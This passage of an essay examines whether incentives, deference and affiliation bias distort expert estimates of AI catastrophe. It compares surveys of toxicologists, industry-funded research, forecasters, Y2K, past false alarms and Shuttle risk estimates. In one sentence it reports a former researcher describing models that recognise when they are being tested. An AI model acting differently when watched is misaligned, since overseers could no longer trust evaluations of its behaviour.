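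The 59 safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 14% to 50%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.35 in log-odds. This wide spread doesn't show that they think independently, because an error they all shared wouldn't change the spread. If their errors were independent, the typical error in the group's central estimate would give a range of roughly 22% to 28%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the range would be roughly 12% to 45%.

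The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. Researchers could estimate the real figure from many questions with known answers, but no such record exists for forecasts of AI catastrophe. The same doubt applies to low estimates. The 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had similar training and could read each other's reasoning, so at a correlation of 0.3 they would be worth about three independent opinions. The formula can show that a group's average is less certain than its size suggests, but not whether that average is too high or too low.

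### When people agree because they share good evidence

A safety researcher might reply that colleagues agree because they have seen the same good evidence. If ten meteorologists look at the same satellite image and all forecast a storm, their agreement is no reason for suspicion, because the image has probably made all their forecasts more accurate.

People can give similar estimates because they are all close to the truth, so agreement does not by itself show bias. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, not their estimates. People who share excellent evidence can give far better estimates than a more varied group that knows little.

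But the ten meteorologists still have only one image. If the satellite is faulty, all ten forecasts will probably be wrong, and showing the image to more people won't fix that. The extra meteorologists mainly help by catching mistakes in how the others read the image. Similarly, ten researchers who have each examined an argument for AI risk provide more evidence than one, as long as each would have reported any flaw they found. People who accept the argument because they trust its author add little evidence beyond the author's own judgment.

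Much of the evidence about AI catastrophe is public, including the main arguments and many experiments on AI systems. A reader who has already studied this evidence and moved their estimate to 15% because of it shouldn't move much further just because 59 other people found it convincing, since that would count the same evidence twice. The reader can still learn from their agreement if those people are better at judging such arguments, or if some of them have seen unpublished results.

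Researchers could probably find out how much of the agreement comes from deference. A survey could ask for two estimates, one that takes other people's views into account and one that ignores them as far as possible. If the second set of estimates varied much more, deference would explain part of the consensus. Researchers could also check whether colleagues change their estimates when an admired forecaster announces a new number without giving new reasons. Those who were deferring would tend to follow, while those relying on shared evidence would have little reason to.

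## Money, careers and reputation

Forecasters' incomes and reputations can depend on the estimates they give. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% for several reasons. The engineer may have found reassuring arguments easier to accept because the alternative was so unwelcome, or may privately think the risk is 20% and prefer not to say so. The company may also have hired someone who already believed 2%, while people who believed 20% applied elsewhere. An incentive can therefore affect what people believe, what they say and who gets the job. A grant for work on AI safety can push estimates up in the same three ways.

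Each effect calls for a different remedy. An anonymous survey may reveal what people have kept to themselves, but it won't correct an estimate they sincerely believe. If hiring is responsible, nobody's estimate has changed, and researchers need to ask people who work elsewhere. No study seems to have separated these effects among AI forecasters, but in older fields researchers have measured how much experts' judgements follow their employers, funders and the publicity they can expect.

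### Toxicologists and their employers

In 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of 170 US toxicologists. They asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical causes cancer in humans. Only 22% of those in industry agreed, compared with about half of those in academia and government. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic call this pattern affiliation bias, meaning that experts' risk judgements differ according to their employer and not their evidence.

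Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the same statement to Canadian toxicologists in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and to toxicologists in Britain in 1994 (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996).

| Survey | Toxicologists | Industry: agree | Academia: agree | Government: agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

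Industry came lowest each time, but the Canadian and British gaps are small enough that either one, taken alone, could be due to chance.

Industry toxicologists were not generally more sceptical of animal tests than academics. In Canada, 68% of them agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, much the same as in academia and government. In Britain, 52% of those in industry agreed, compared with 37% of academics. When a statement specified that an animal test had found cancer, agreement among industry toxicologists was 26 points lower in Canada and 22 points lower in Britain. Among academics it was 13 points lower in Canada and slightly higher in Britain. This pattern is consistent with people looking harder for flaws in evidence that threatens their employer's products.

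Differences in knowledge could also explain some of the gap. Industry toxicologists did more product testing, so they may have known better how often a very large dose causes cancer in rats when a normal dose is harmless to people. Of all the British respondents, 86% thought that effects seen only at high doses lead animal studies to overestimate human risk. Women rated most hazards higher than men did, and they made up 23% of the British respondents in industry, compared with 38% in academia. But even if women were 20 points more likely than men to agree with the cancer statement, this would explain only about 3 points of the 10-point gap.

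The British ratings of individual hazards suggest that people's choice of employer mattered too. Academics were over 15 points more likely than industry toxicologists to see at least a moderate risk in prescription drugs and workplace chemicals, where companies have money at stake. The gap was just as large for alcohol and suntanning. A chemical company gains nothing if its employees worry less about suntanning, so people who worry less about hazards in general may be more willing to work in industry.

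None of the surveys shows which group was right. The evidence was ambiguous enough that only 8 of the 312 British toxicologists matched a US expert panel's verdicts on all four animal studies of a single chemical. Neil and colleagues describe affiliation bias as a natural result of such ambiguity. Evidence about AI catastrophe is far more ambiguous than a study of rats, so employers could have more influence on how people interpret it.

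### Company funding in medicine

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published an analysis of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) did. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero adjusted for the articles' quality, topic, year and peer review. Passive smoking does cause disease, so in this case the group with industry ties was clearly wrong.

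Funding has a smaller effect on clinical studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

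The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on standard checks of research methods, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to biases that the standard checks miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, for instance, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the difference may not come from bias, because companies have reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work. But the sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results, which a better product can't explain.

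Opinion pieces resemble estimates of AI catastrophe more closely than trials do. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* covers opinion pieces about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Of the 80 pieces with industry funding or authors who had financial conflicts, 67 (84%) took a positive view of the drug, compared with 55 of the other 141 (39%).

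The favourable view was therefore about 1.3 times as common with industry money as without it in clinical studies, 2.1 times in the varenicline pieces and 7 times in the passive smoking reviews. These subjects differ in many ways, but the order makes sense if money matters more where authors have more freedom to interpret the evidence. The money may not have changed anyone's mind, since a company can look for authors who already agree with it and pay them to write.

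Money can also push conclusions towards alarm. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examines reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Of the 22 reviews written by authors with financial ties to the food industry, 18 reached favourable conclusions. The other four were unfavourable, and competitors of the sweetener industry had funded all of them. Readers who knew only that the authors had taken food industry money would have expected those four to be favourable too.

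### Forecasters who gain from standing out

Economic forecasters can profit from publicity as well as from accuracy. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all have the same information and gain publicity by being right when others are wrong.

Suppose 20 forecasters all know that next year's growth has a 70% chance of being strong and a 30% chance of being weak. Those who predict correctly share publicity worth $100,000. If all 20 predict strong growth, each can expect 70% of a twentieth of that, or $3,500. A forecaster who switches to weak growth has a 30% chance of getting the full $100,000, worth $30,000 on average. Others will follow until 14 predict strong growth and 6 predict weak growth, when each can expect $5,000. The six who predict weak growth have the same beliefs about the economy as the other 14, but chose a forecast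 that fewer people were making.

Laster and colleagues found support for the model in 20 years of growth forecasts from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Independent forecasters, who depend more on publicity, strayed further from the consensus than those at banks and industrial firms. In 1990, the economist Takatoshi Ito found a different bias among forecasters at companies, whose predictions of the yen–dollar exchange rate leaned in whichever direction would benefit their employer.

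Publicity may also matter more at some stages of a career. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate predictions as they became older and more established. He used two decades of *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts, according to The University of Chicago Magazine. Lamont, who had once worked for a forecasting firm, thought that firms pay forecasters for their reputation. A well-known forecaster can probably survive a badly wrong prediction that would end a beginner's career.

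*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) tested Lamont's result on another survey and contradicted it. The most relevant difference between the two surveys' methods is probably that *Business Week* printed forecasters' names, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters kept them anonymous. If so, the established forecasters were changing what they said in public but not what they believed.

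The estimates that AI researchers gave under their own names in September 2026 were also much higher than the median in the 2023 author survey, which reported only group results. However, those researchers chose to speak, and three years of AI progress separate the two sets of estimates. Asking the same employees twice, once anonymously and once for publication, would be more informative.

The economic model fits AI catastrophe imperfectly. An economist who predicts a recession looks foolish within a year if none comes, which limits how far a forecaster will go for attention. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 30%, or at 0.1%, gets the attention now and will probably never see that estimate tested. A low estimate can also stand out, as it would in a group where everyone else says 50%.

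### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

People's private spending can show whether they believe what they say at work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and sold them, a business called securitisation. If managers in that business had known that house prices were about to collapse and kept quiet to protect their bonuses, we would expect them to have been careful with their own homes.

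Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested this in a 2014 study by comparing the home purchases and sales of about 400 mid-level securitisation managers with those of stock analysts and lawyers who had no part in the housing business. On average, the managers did not sell before the crash or hold back from buying during the boom of 2004 to 2006, and some groups bought especially aggressively.

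The managers apparently believed in the housing market, so deliberate deception was probably not the main problem. Their bonuses may have made optimism attractive, or the business may have recruited people who were already optimistic. Housing choices are an imperfect measure of belief, because families also move for schools and jobs, and the study didn't cover the top executives. Still, a sincere expert with an incentive can be as wrong as a dishonest one, so sincerity is not enough to clear either AI company staff or safety researchers of bias.

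### Pressures on AI company staff to reassure

Staff at AI companies often own company shares, which give them a reason to hope that AI is safe, but less reason to keep quiet than one might expect. If an employee holds $5 million in shares and a public warning lowers the company's value by 0.1%, the employee loses $5,000, which is little compared with the risk of losing a job or annoying the people who decide on promotions.

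A contract can greatly increase how much money people lose by speaking out. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI withdrew the terms after the news broke.

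Such agreements change what the public hears without changing what anyone thinks. If ten researchers leave a company and six are worried, an outsider who hears from all ten learns that 60% are worried. If the agreement silences three of the worried researchers, the outsider hears from only seven people, of whom three, or 43%, are worried. The public record from before May 2024 may therefore make former OpenAI staff look less worried than they were.

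Attachment to the work can affect belief itself. Someone who has spent ten years on neural networks may find it painful to conclude that the field threatens everyone. A researcher can also admit the danger and still find a reason to continue. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said the company was racing because it believed it was the only responsible AI developer (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). That belief makes the work seem necessary however high the risk, so attachment doesn't always produce a low estimate.

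Surveys that compare researchers by employer have found only slight signs of these pressures. In the 2023 author survey, industry and academia had the same median, with no gap like the one among American toxicologists. O'Donovan and colleagues did find that industry researchers were more likely to say the public worries too much. Neither survey separated out staff at the frontier companies, who hold the most valuable shares.

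### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He said that neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani 2026, Associated Press) and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

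Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, because employees must stay for six months before their shares vest, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Other researchers had left AI companies over safety, but only after working there for years and presumably receiving their shares.

Coxon still had a financial interest in AI through his OpenAI shares. It is hard to say which way they influenced him. They will probably lose value if his warning leads to strict regulation, but they may gain if it persuades investors that AI will soon be immensely powerful. The value of the Anthropic shares is also unknown, and a researcher with his experience could probably find another well-paid job.

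Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September (Forlini, 2026), and he was on CNN the evening after he published it. The speaker of New York's City Council then invited him to testify at a hearing on 5 October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). But this attention could have influenced his decision to resign only if he expected it, and few resignations attract an audience of that size. Alex Turner, who had worked on preventing AI catastrophe, left Google DeepMind in June and publicly backed Coxon's claim in September.

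The case only weakly supports the idea that employment keeps worried staff silent. Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction above 10%, was working for Anthropic when he replied in agreement to Coxon's post about colleagues' fears, 83 minutes after it appeared. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called the fear common among her peers. Agreeing with Coxon may have done little harm to their standing among colleagues, and may even have won them respect.

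Coxon described a subtler pressure, saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate what they believe. But this is one former employee's account, and the people who confide in a worried colleague may not be typical.

Coxon's resignation is better evidence of what insiders think than of hidden dangers. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would under pressure. He also described models that recognise when researchers are testing them, but this was already public knowledge. Someone who had followed the published research should therefore change their estimate less than someone who assumes that Coxon saw something secret.

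### What the employees' statement cost its signers

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 warned of a "real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. In doing so, they appeared to speak against their employers' interests.

Many of their employers' leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Employees at these companies had little reason to fear losing their jobs for agreeing with their leaders, and some may have felt pressure to sign. The statement is good evidence that staff can discuss the danger openly, but because signing carried little risk, each signature is weaker evidence about AI itself.

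The request also protected the companies from what they feared most, which was falling behind by slowing down alone. The statement says each company is under strong pressure not to do that, and the tools it asks for would control the pace of all frontier AI development. A joint slowdown would let the leading companies keep their lead, but it could still cost them a lot of revenue, so self-interest alone doesn't easily explain the request.

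Seventy-six of the signers, about one in fifteen, added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", and other comments stressed how fast AI was improving or the need for international cooperation. The signers did not all have the same worry, and the statement doesn't show how many employees saw it and decided not to sign.

### Rewards for alarm

Safety researchers have an interest in the danger being real, because their grants, jobs and standing depend on other people taking it seriously. An organisation that exists to prevent AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if it put the risk at 0.1%.

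Most people don't enter AI safety to become rich or famous, but their careers could still influence their estimates, depending on what would happen to them if they changed their minds. A technical researcher with machine learning skills could probably move to ordinary AI work and earn as much or more, so they have little financial reason to stay worried. A policy analyst who knows mainly about AI catastrophe has fewer alternatives.

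Losing friends and standing may be harder to accept than losing a salary. A safety researcher who lowers an estimate of AI catastrophe from 30% to 1% implies that colleagues have devoted their careers to a minor problem. A sceptical professor who raises an estimate from 1% to 30% risks the same losses in a department that laughs at the idea.

Funding can also shift published estimates without changing anyone's mind. If a funder pays for research on AI catastrophe, people who think the risk is high will write most of the applications, and those who win grants will have more time to publish. A drug company can have a similar effect when it pays authors who already like its product. No study seems to have compared safety researchers' estimates by source of funding, as Barnes and Bero did for tobacco, so the size of the effect is unknown.

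Public attention favours alarm more clearly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine AI researchers and executives within three days of Coxon's post. A researcher who resigned because their company worried too much about AI risk would probably not reach 150 million people.

### Do warnings advertise AI?

Some critics think that companies benefit when their staff warn of extinction, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a safe bet" that someone profits from such talk. Shendruk also argues that this talk distracts people from present harms, such as fraud and faulty self-driving cars, and from the question of who should regulate AI.

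Marketing could explain the warnings only if fear attracted more investors and customers than it drove away, and if that motive influenced the people giving the warnings. The companies' finances make the idea plausible. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and Zeteo asked whether its worried staff would sacrifice their equity once the sale brought in billions. One employee, Drake Thomas, had said he would give up all of his for a 1% better chance of survival. He gave up no equity by saying this, whereas Coxon left before his shares vested.

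The warnings often make poor advertising. A company that wanted to sell fear might say that AI is dangerous and that only that company can be trusted. Coxon contradicted the second claim by accusing both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger did not make that claim for Anthropic, writing that it was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to have one.

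The employees' statement fits the marketing explanation better, because investors might be excited by its claim that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But the claim could also serve as a warning, and readers can't tell from the wording which the signers intended.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines are some evidence against the claim that extinction talk distracts people, though politicians might react differently from the public, and years of coverage might have a different effect from a few headlines. Even if warnings did distract people, that wouldn't be evidence that the speakers don't believe them.

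A more modest version of the explanation seems more likely. Companies may tolerate sincere warnings because these do little damage or bring some benefit, but would discipline staff who revealed something commercially harmful. Their tolerance would affect which sincere opinions reach the public, without requiring Hubinger or anyone else to invent a number.

### How far a costly warning should move an estimate

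A statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker in some way, usually deserves more weight than one that benefits the speaker. Bayes' rule shows how much more. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. All inputs below are illustrative.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is on course for catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. The reader also thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain researcher would issue a warning against their own interests if the danger were real, and a 10% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a warning raises the odds to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%.

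Now suppose one in three researchers would issue a warning whether or not the danger is real, to gain attention or the respect of their peers, and the rest behave as before. The chance of a warning is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 50%, or 67%, if the danger is real, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 10%, or 40%, if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.67, and the reader's estimate rises only from 5% to 8%.

| Illustrative case | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a warning |
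|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only cost the speaker | 50% | 10% | 5 | 21% |
| Alarm also pays one in three researchers | 67% | 40% | 1.67 | 8% |

Coxon's case probably lies between the two. He gave up shares and a job, which few people would do for attention alone, but he could expect a sympathetic audience and he kept his OpenAI shares. The calculation also assumes that the reader chose the researcher before knowing who would speak, but people heard about Coxon because he resigned.

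That difference can remove most of the effect. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 1% chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is real and a 0.2% chance if it isn't. Each resignation is five times as likely if the danger is real. But the chance that at least one researcher resigns is almost 100% in the first case and 86% in the second, a ratio of only 1.16. A reader who thought the danger had a 5% chance of being real, and who learns only that somebody has resigned, should raise that to about 6%. The number of resignations would be much more informative, with ten expected if the danger is real and two if it isn't, as long as the researchers decide independently. Coxon's colleagues did not speak independently, since many were replying to him.

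Unlike rewards for alarm, pressure to keep quiet can make silence less informative without making warnings less informative. Suppose a contract silences half of the researchers who would have spoken, whether or not the danger is real. The chance of a warning falls from 50% to 25% if the danger is real, and from 10% to 5% if it is not. The ratio is still 5, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate as much as before. A researcher's silence should lower the estimate from 5% to 2.8% without the contract, but only to 4% with it.

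The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. When an AI company's spokesperson calls the technology safe, readers should barely change their estimate, because the spokesperson would probably say so whether or not it was true. A safety researcher who gives up a grant after concluding that the danger is small provides much stronger evidence. If a researcher were five times more likely to do this in a world where AI is safe than in one where it isn't, a reader's estimate of catastrophe should fall from 5% to about 1%.

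## Past false alarms and false reassurances about technology

Many past warnings and reassurances about technology have since proved right or wrong, so we can use them to check whether people err in the direction that suits them. A false alarm is a serious warning about a hazard that turns out to be minor or nonexistent. In 1976, for example, US health officials prepared for a deadly swine flu pandemic that never came. A false reassurance is a claim that something is safe when it turns out to be seriously harmful. For decades, companies that sold leaded petrol said it did the public no harm, while the lead was damaging children's brains.

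Some warnings are harder to classify as right or wrong because people acted on them. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst, the owner repairs it, and the dam holds. The repairs may have saved the town below, or the dam may never have needed them, and the dam looks the same in both cases. Comparing it with a similar dam whose owner ignored the same warning would help show whether the repairs were needed.

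### The year 2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. People feared power cuts, lost bank records and aircraft failing in flight (Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*). The US spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000). Hundreds of faults followed, including late Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite, but there was no serious disruption.

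The committee judged the Y2K spending necessary. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of it was wasted. Both had reputations to protect. The committee had promoted preparation for almost two years, and Quiggin, an economist, had written newspaper columns in 1999 predicting that the bug might never cause trouble. Thomas, who has defended the repairs, led the consulting firm Deloitte's international teams on the problem, according to Columbia Engineering.

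Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small firms everywhere waited to fix whatever broke. None of them suffered serious failures. Even the committee called the lack of serious failures abroad "somewhat surprising".

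Defenders of the repairs reply that these places were less careless than they looked. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that big Italian companies treated the bug as a global problem and that countries that started early helped the others. The committee adds that outsiders underestimated how much repair work was done in the last two months of 1999. Quiggin answers that if late starters could copy the leaders so cheaply, Australia should have started late too.

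A rough calculation shows why countries that made few repairs are such important evidence about the Y2K bug. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that the bug would have caused serious disruption without repairs. If thorough repairs had a 95% chance of preventing it, a quiet New Year in the US lowers the estimate only to 49%. If a country with few repairs had a 50% chance of escaping a real danger, one such quiet country then lowers the estimate to 32%, and four lower it to about 6%. The true drop would be smaller because the four countries used similar software, so their chances of escaping were not independent.

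Forecasters overestimated one part of the Y2K risk, whatever the repairs achieved. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The bug was real, though. *Y2K*, a forum post that recommends the episode as a model for AI safety, says a lot of critical infrastructure failed in testing. Those failures show that the repairs fixed something, but not that society would have collapsed without them.

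Quiggin attributes the overreaction to fear of blame. A manager who proposed waiting would gain little if nothing broke and could be sued if something did. One who ordered full repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. This pressure favours alarm and can affect even people who have nothing to sell.

### The study of 88 alleged false alarms

The largest collection of older cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Its first volume, in 2001, contained 14 case studies of hazards that governments had neglected despite warnings. The editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume.

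One study collected 88 examples that other writers had called overreactions and checked each against scientific reviews. A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
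| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the 1976 swine flu programme, US reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

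More than 4 of the 88 warnings were false. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, and it frightened many parents, but it is not among the 4 because no regulator restricted the vaccine. If all 11 alarms that led to no regulatory restriction were false, 15 of the 43 cases outside the uncertain and mixed categories (35%) would be false alarms. The true share is lower, because at least one of the 11, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, did injure women.

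The standard of proof also makes it hard to confirm that an alarm was false. Researchers can establish harm with a few good studies but can rarely rule it out, so a baseless fear can remain "uncertain" for decades. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the team also labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox writes that in some cases they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or statistical associations as proven causes. The team's list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that US food regulators regard as generally safe.

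The study appeared in a publication that openly favours the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a plausible hazard before the proof is complete. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced". In a later chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* argues that much of the opposition to precaution comes from vested interests and from scientists who demand very strong evidence. Someone with the opposite sympathies could have sorted many of the borderline cases differently, though the publication's leaning doesn't invalidate the 88 verdicts.

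The sociologist Allan Mazur classified some of these cases differently. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, an article in his publisher's magazine, *Resources*, describes his review of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false alarms. Hansen and Tickner took seven of their cases from Mazur's book and accepted none as a false positive. One was the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries, which the *Resources* article calls a false alarm and Hansen and Tickner call undecided.

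Mazur's rate is probably the better guide to how often warnings are false, because another researcher had chosen the 31 cases by 1977, when the truth about many of them was still unclear. Hansen and Tickner's list is more useful for studying reassurance, because somebody had dismissed every case on it as an overreaction. Even if Cox is right about some of the 28 "real risks", the critics were wrong to dismiss the damage to the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

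Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Rachel Carson was an exception, as she wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and citizen and was right about the harm to wildlife. The amount of hype a warning received had no bearing on whether it was true.

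### Famine, flu, gene splicing and leaded petrol

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programmes. Famines in that decade killed a few million. Ehrlich studied butterflies rather than crops, but his book sold about two million copies and made him a regular guest on American television. Agricultural scientists had more direct knowledge of the harvests. Their new seeds worked, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, though critics could say the scientists had an interest in promoting their own seeds.

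Ehrlich's forecast does not count as a warning that prevented the harm. Plant breeders had developed the new wheat before the book appeared, and Indian farmers were already sowing it. Ehrlich also said no such effort could succeed in time. He was right that the population would grow quickly, but he underestimated how far people would adapt.

The swine flu warning came from people much better placed to judge the risk. In January 1976, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and earlier new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Ford's expert advisers unanimously backed vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare neurological disease. The pandemic didn't occur in any country, so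 the American vaccinations can't have prevented it.

Some people had doubted the plan. One member of the official vaccine committee suggested storing the vaccine until the virus spread, but the minutes record no real discussion of this. British researchers infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms. Two congressmen suspected that vaccine makers would profit. The health officials were probably motivated more by fear of blame than by money, since an epidemic without a vaccine would have been a far worse failure than an unused vaccine. Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was still defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

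In 1974, 11 molecular biologists led by Paul Berg warned about work in their own field, which had learned to combine DNA from different organisms. They asked colleagues to postpone some experiments in case altered bacteria spread disease. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules in 1975, and the US government issued formal guidelines the next year. The biologists stood to lose time and discoveries by delaying, but they may also have hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from doing it.

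James Watson, one of the 11 signers, soon decided that the danger was imaginary and argued against the rules. Another signer, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, so people in the field also gained financial reasons to say the work was safe. From 1978 the government relaxed the rules, and laboratories did vast numbers of these experiments without starting a known epidemic. This record makes the original fear look exaggerated for ordinary experiments, but it is weaker evidence about the most dangerous ones, which researchers continued to restrict.

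The people who reassured the public about leaded petrol had the most to gain from it. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey owned the Ethyl Corporation, which sold a lead additive that made engines run smoothly. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil site that was making the additive. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public as well. An official committee examined drivers and garage workers for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. For the next four decades, the lead industry paid for most of that research, and the industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that ordinary exposure was safe.

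Independent researchers eventually showed otherwise. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that people carried far more lead than was natural. In 1979 Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Needleman later co-wrote the chapter on lead in *Late lessons from early warnings*, so the collection's account of the dispute comes partly from a participant. But the evidence doesn't depend on him. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the US removed lead from petrol.

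### Space Shuttle engineers and managers

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

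The engineers had data from nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, in which NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it just below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

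NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about 1 loss in 68 flights. The chance of exactly two losses was 24% if the engineers' figure was right for every flight, and about 1 in 1.1 million if the managers' figure was. A NASA official later gave the pre-Challenger estimate as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Exactly two losses would still be more than 2,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under that estimate.

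The engineers were too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different stages of the programme. It put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). collectSPACE's coverage of the study gave 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, up to and including Challenger's last.

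| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| Record of all 135 flights | 1 in 68 |
| NASA's recalculation, first flight | 1 in 12 |
| NASA's recalculation, flights just before Challenger | 1 in 10 |

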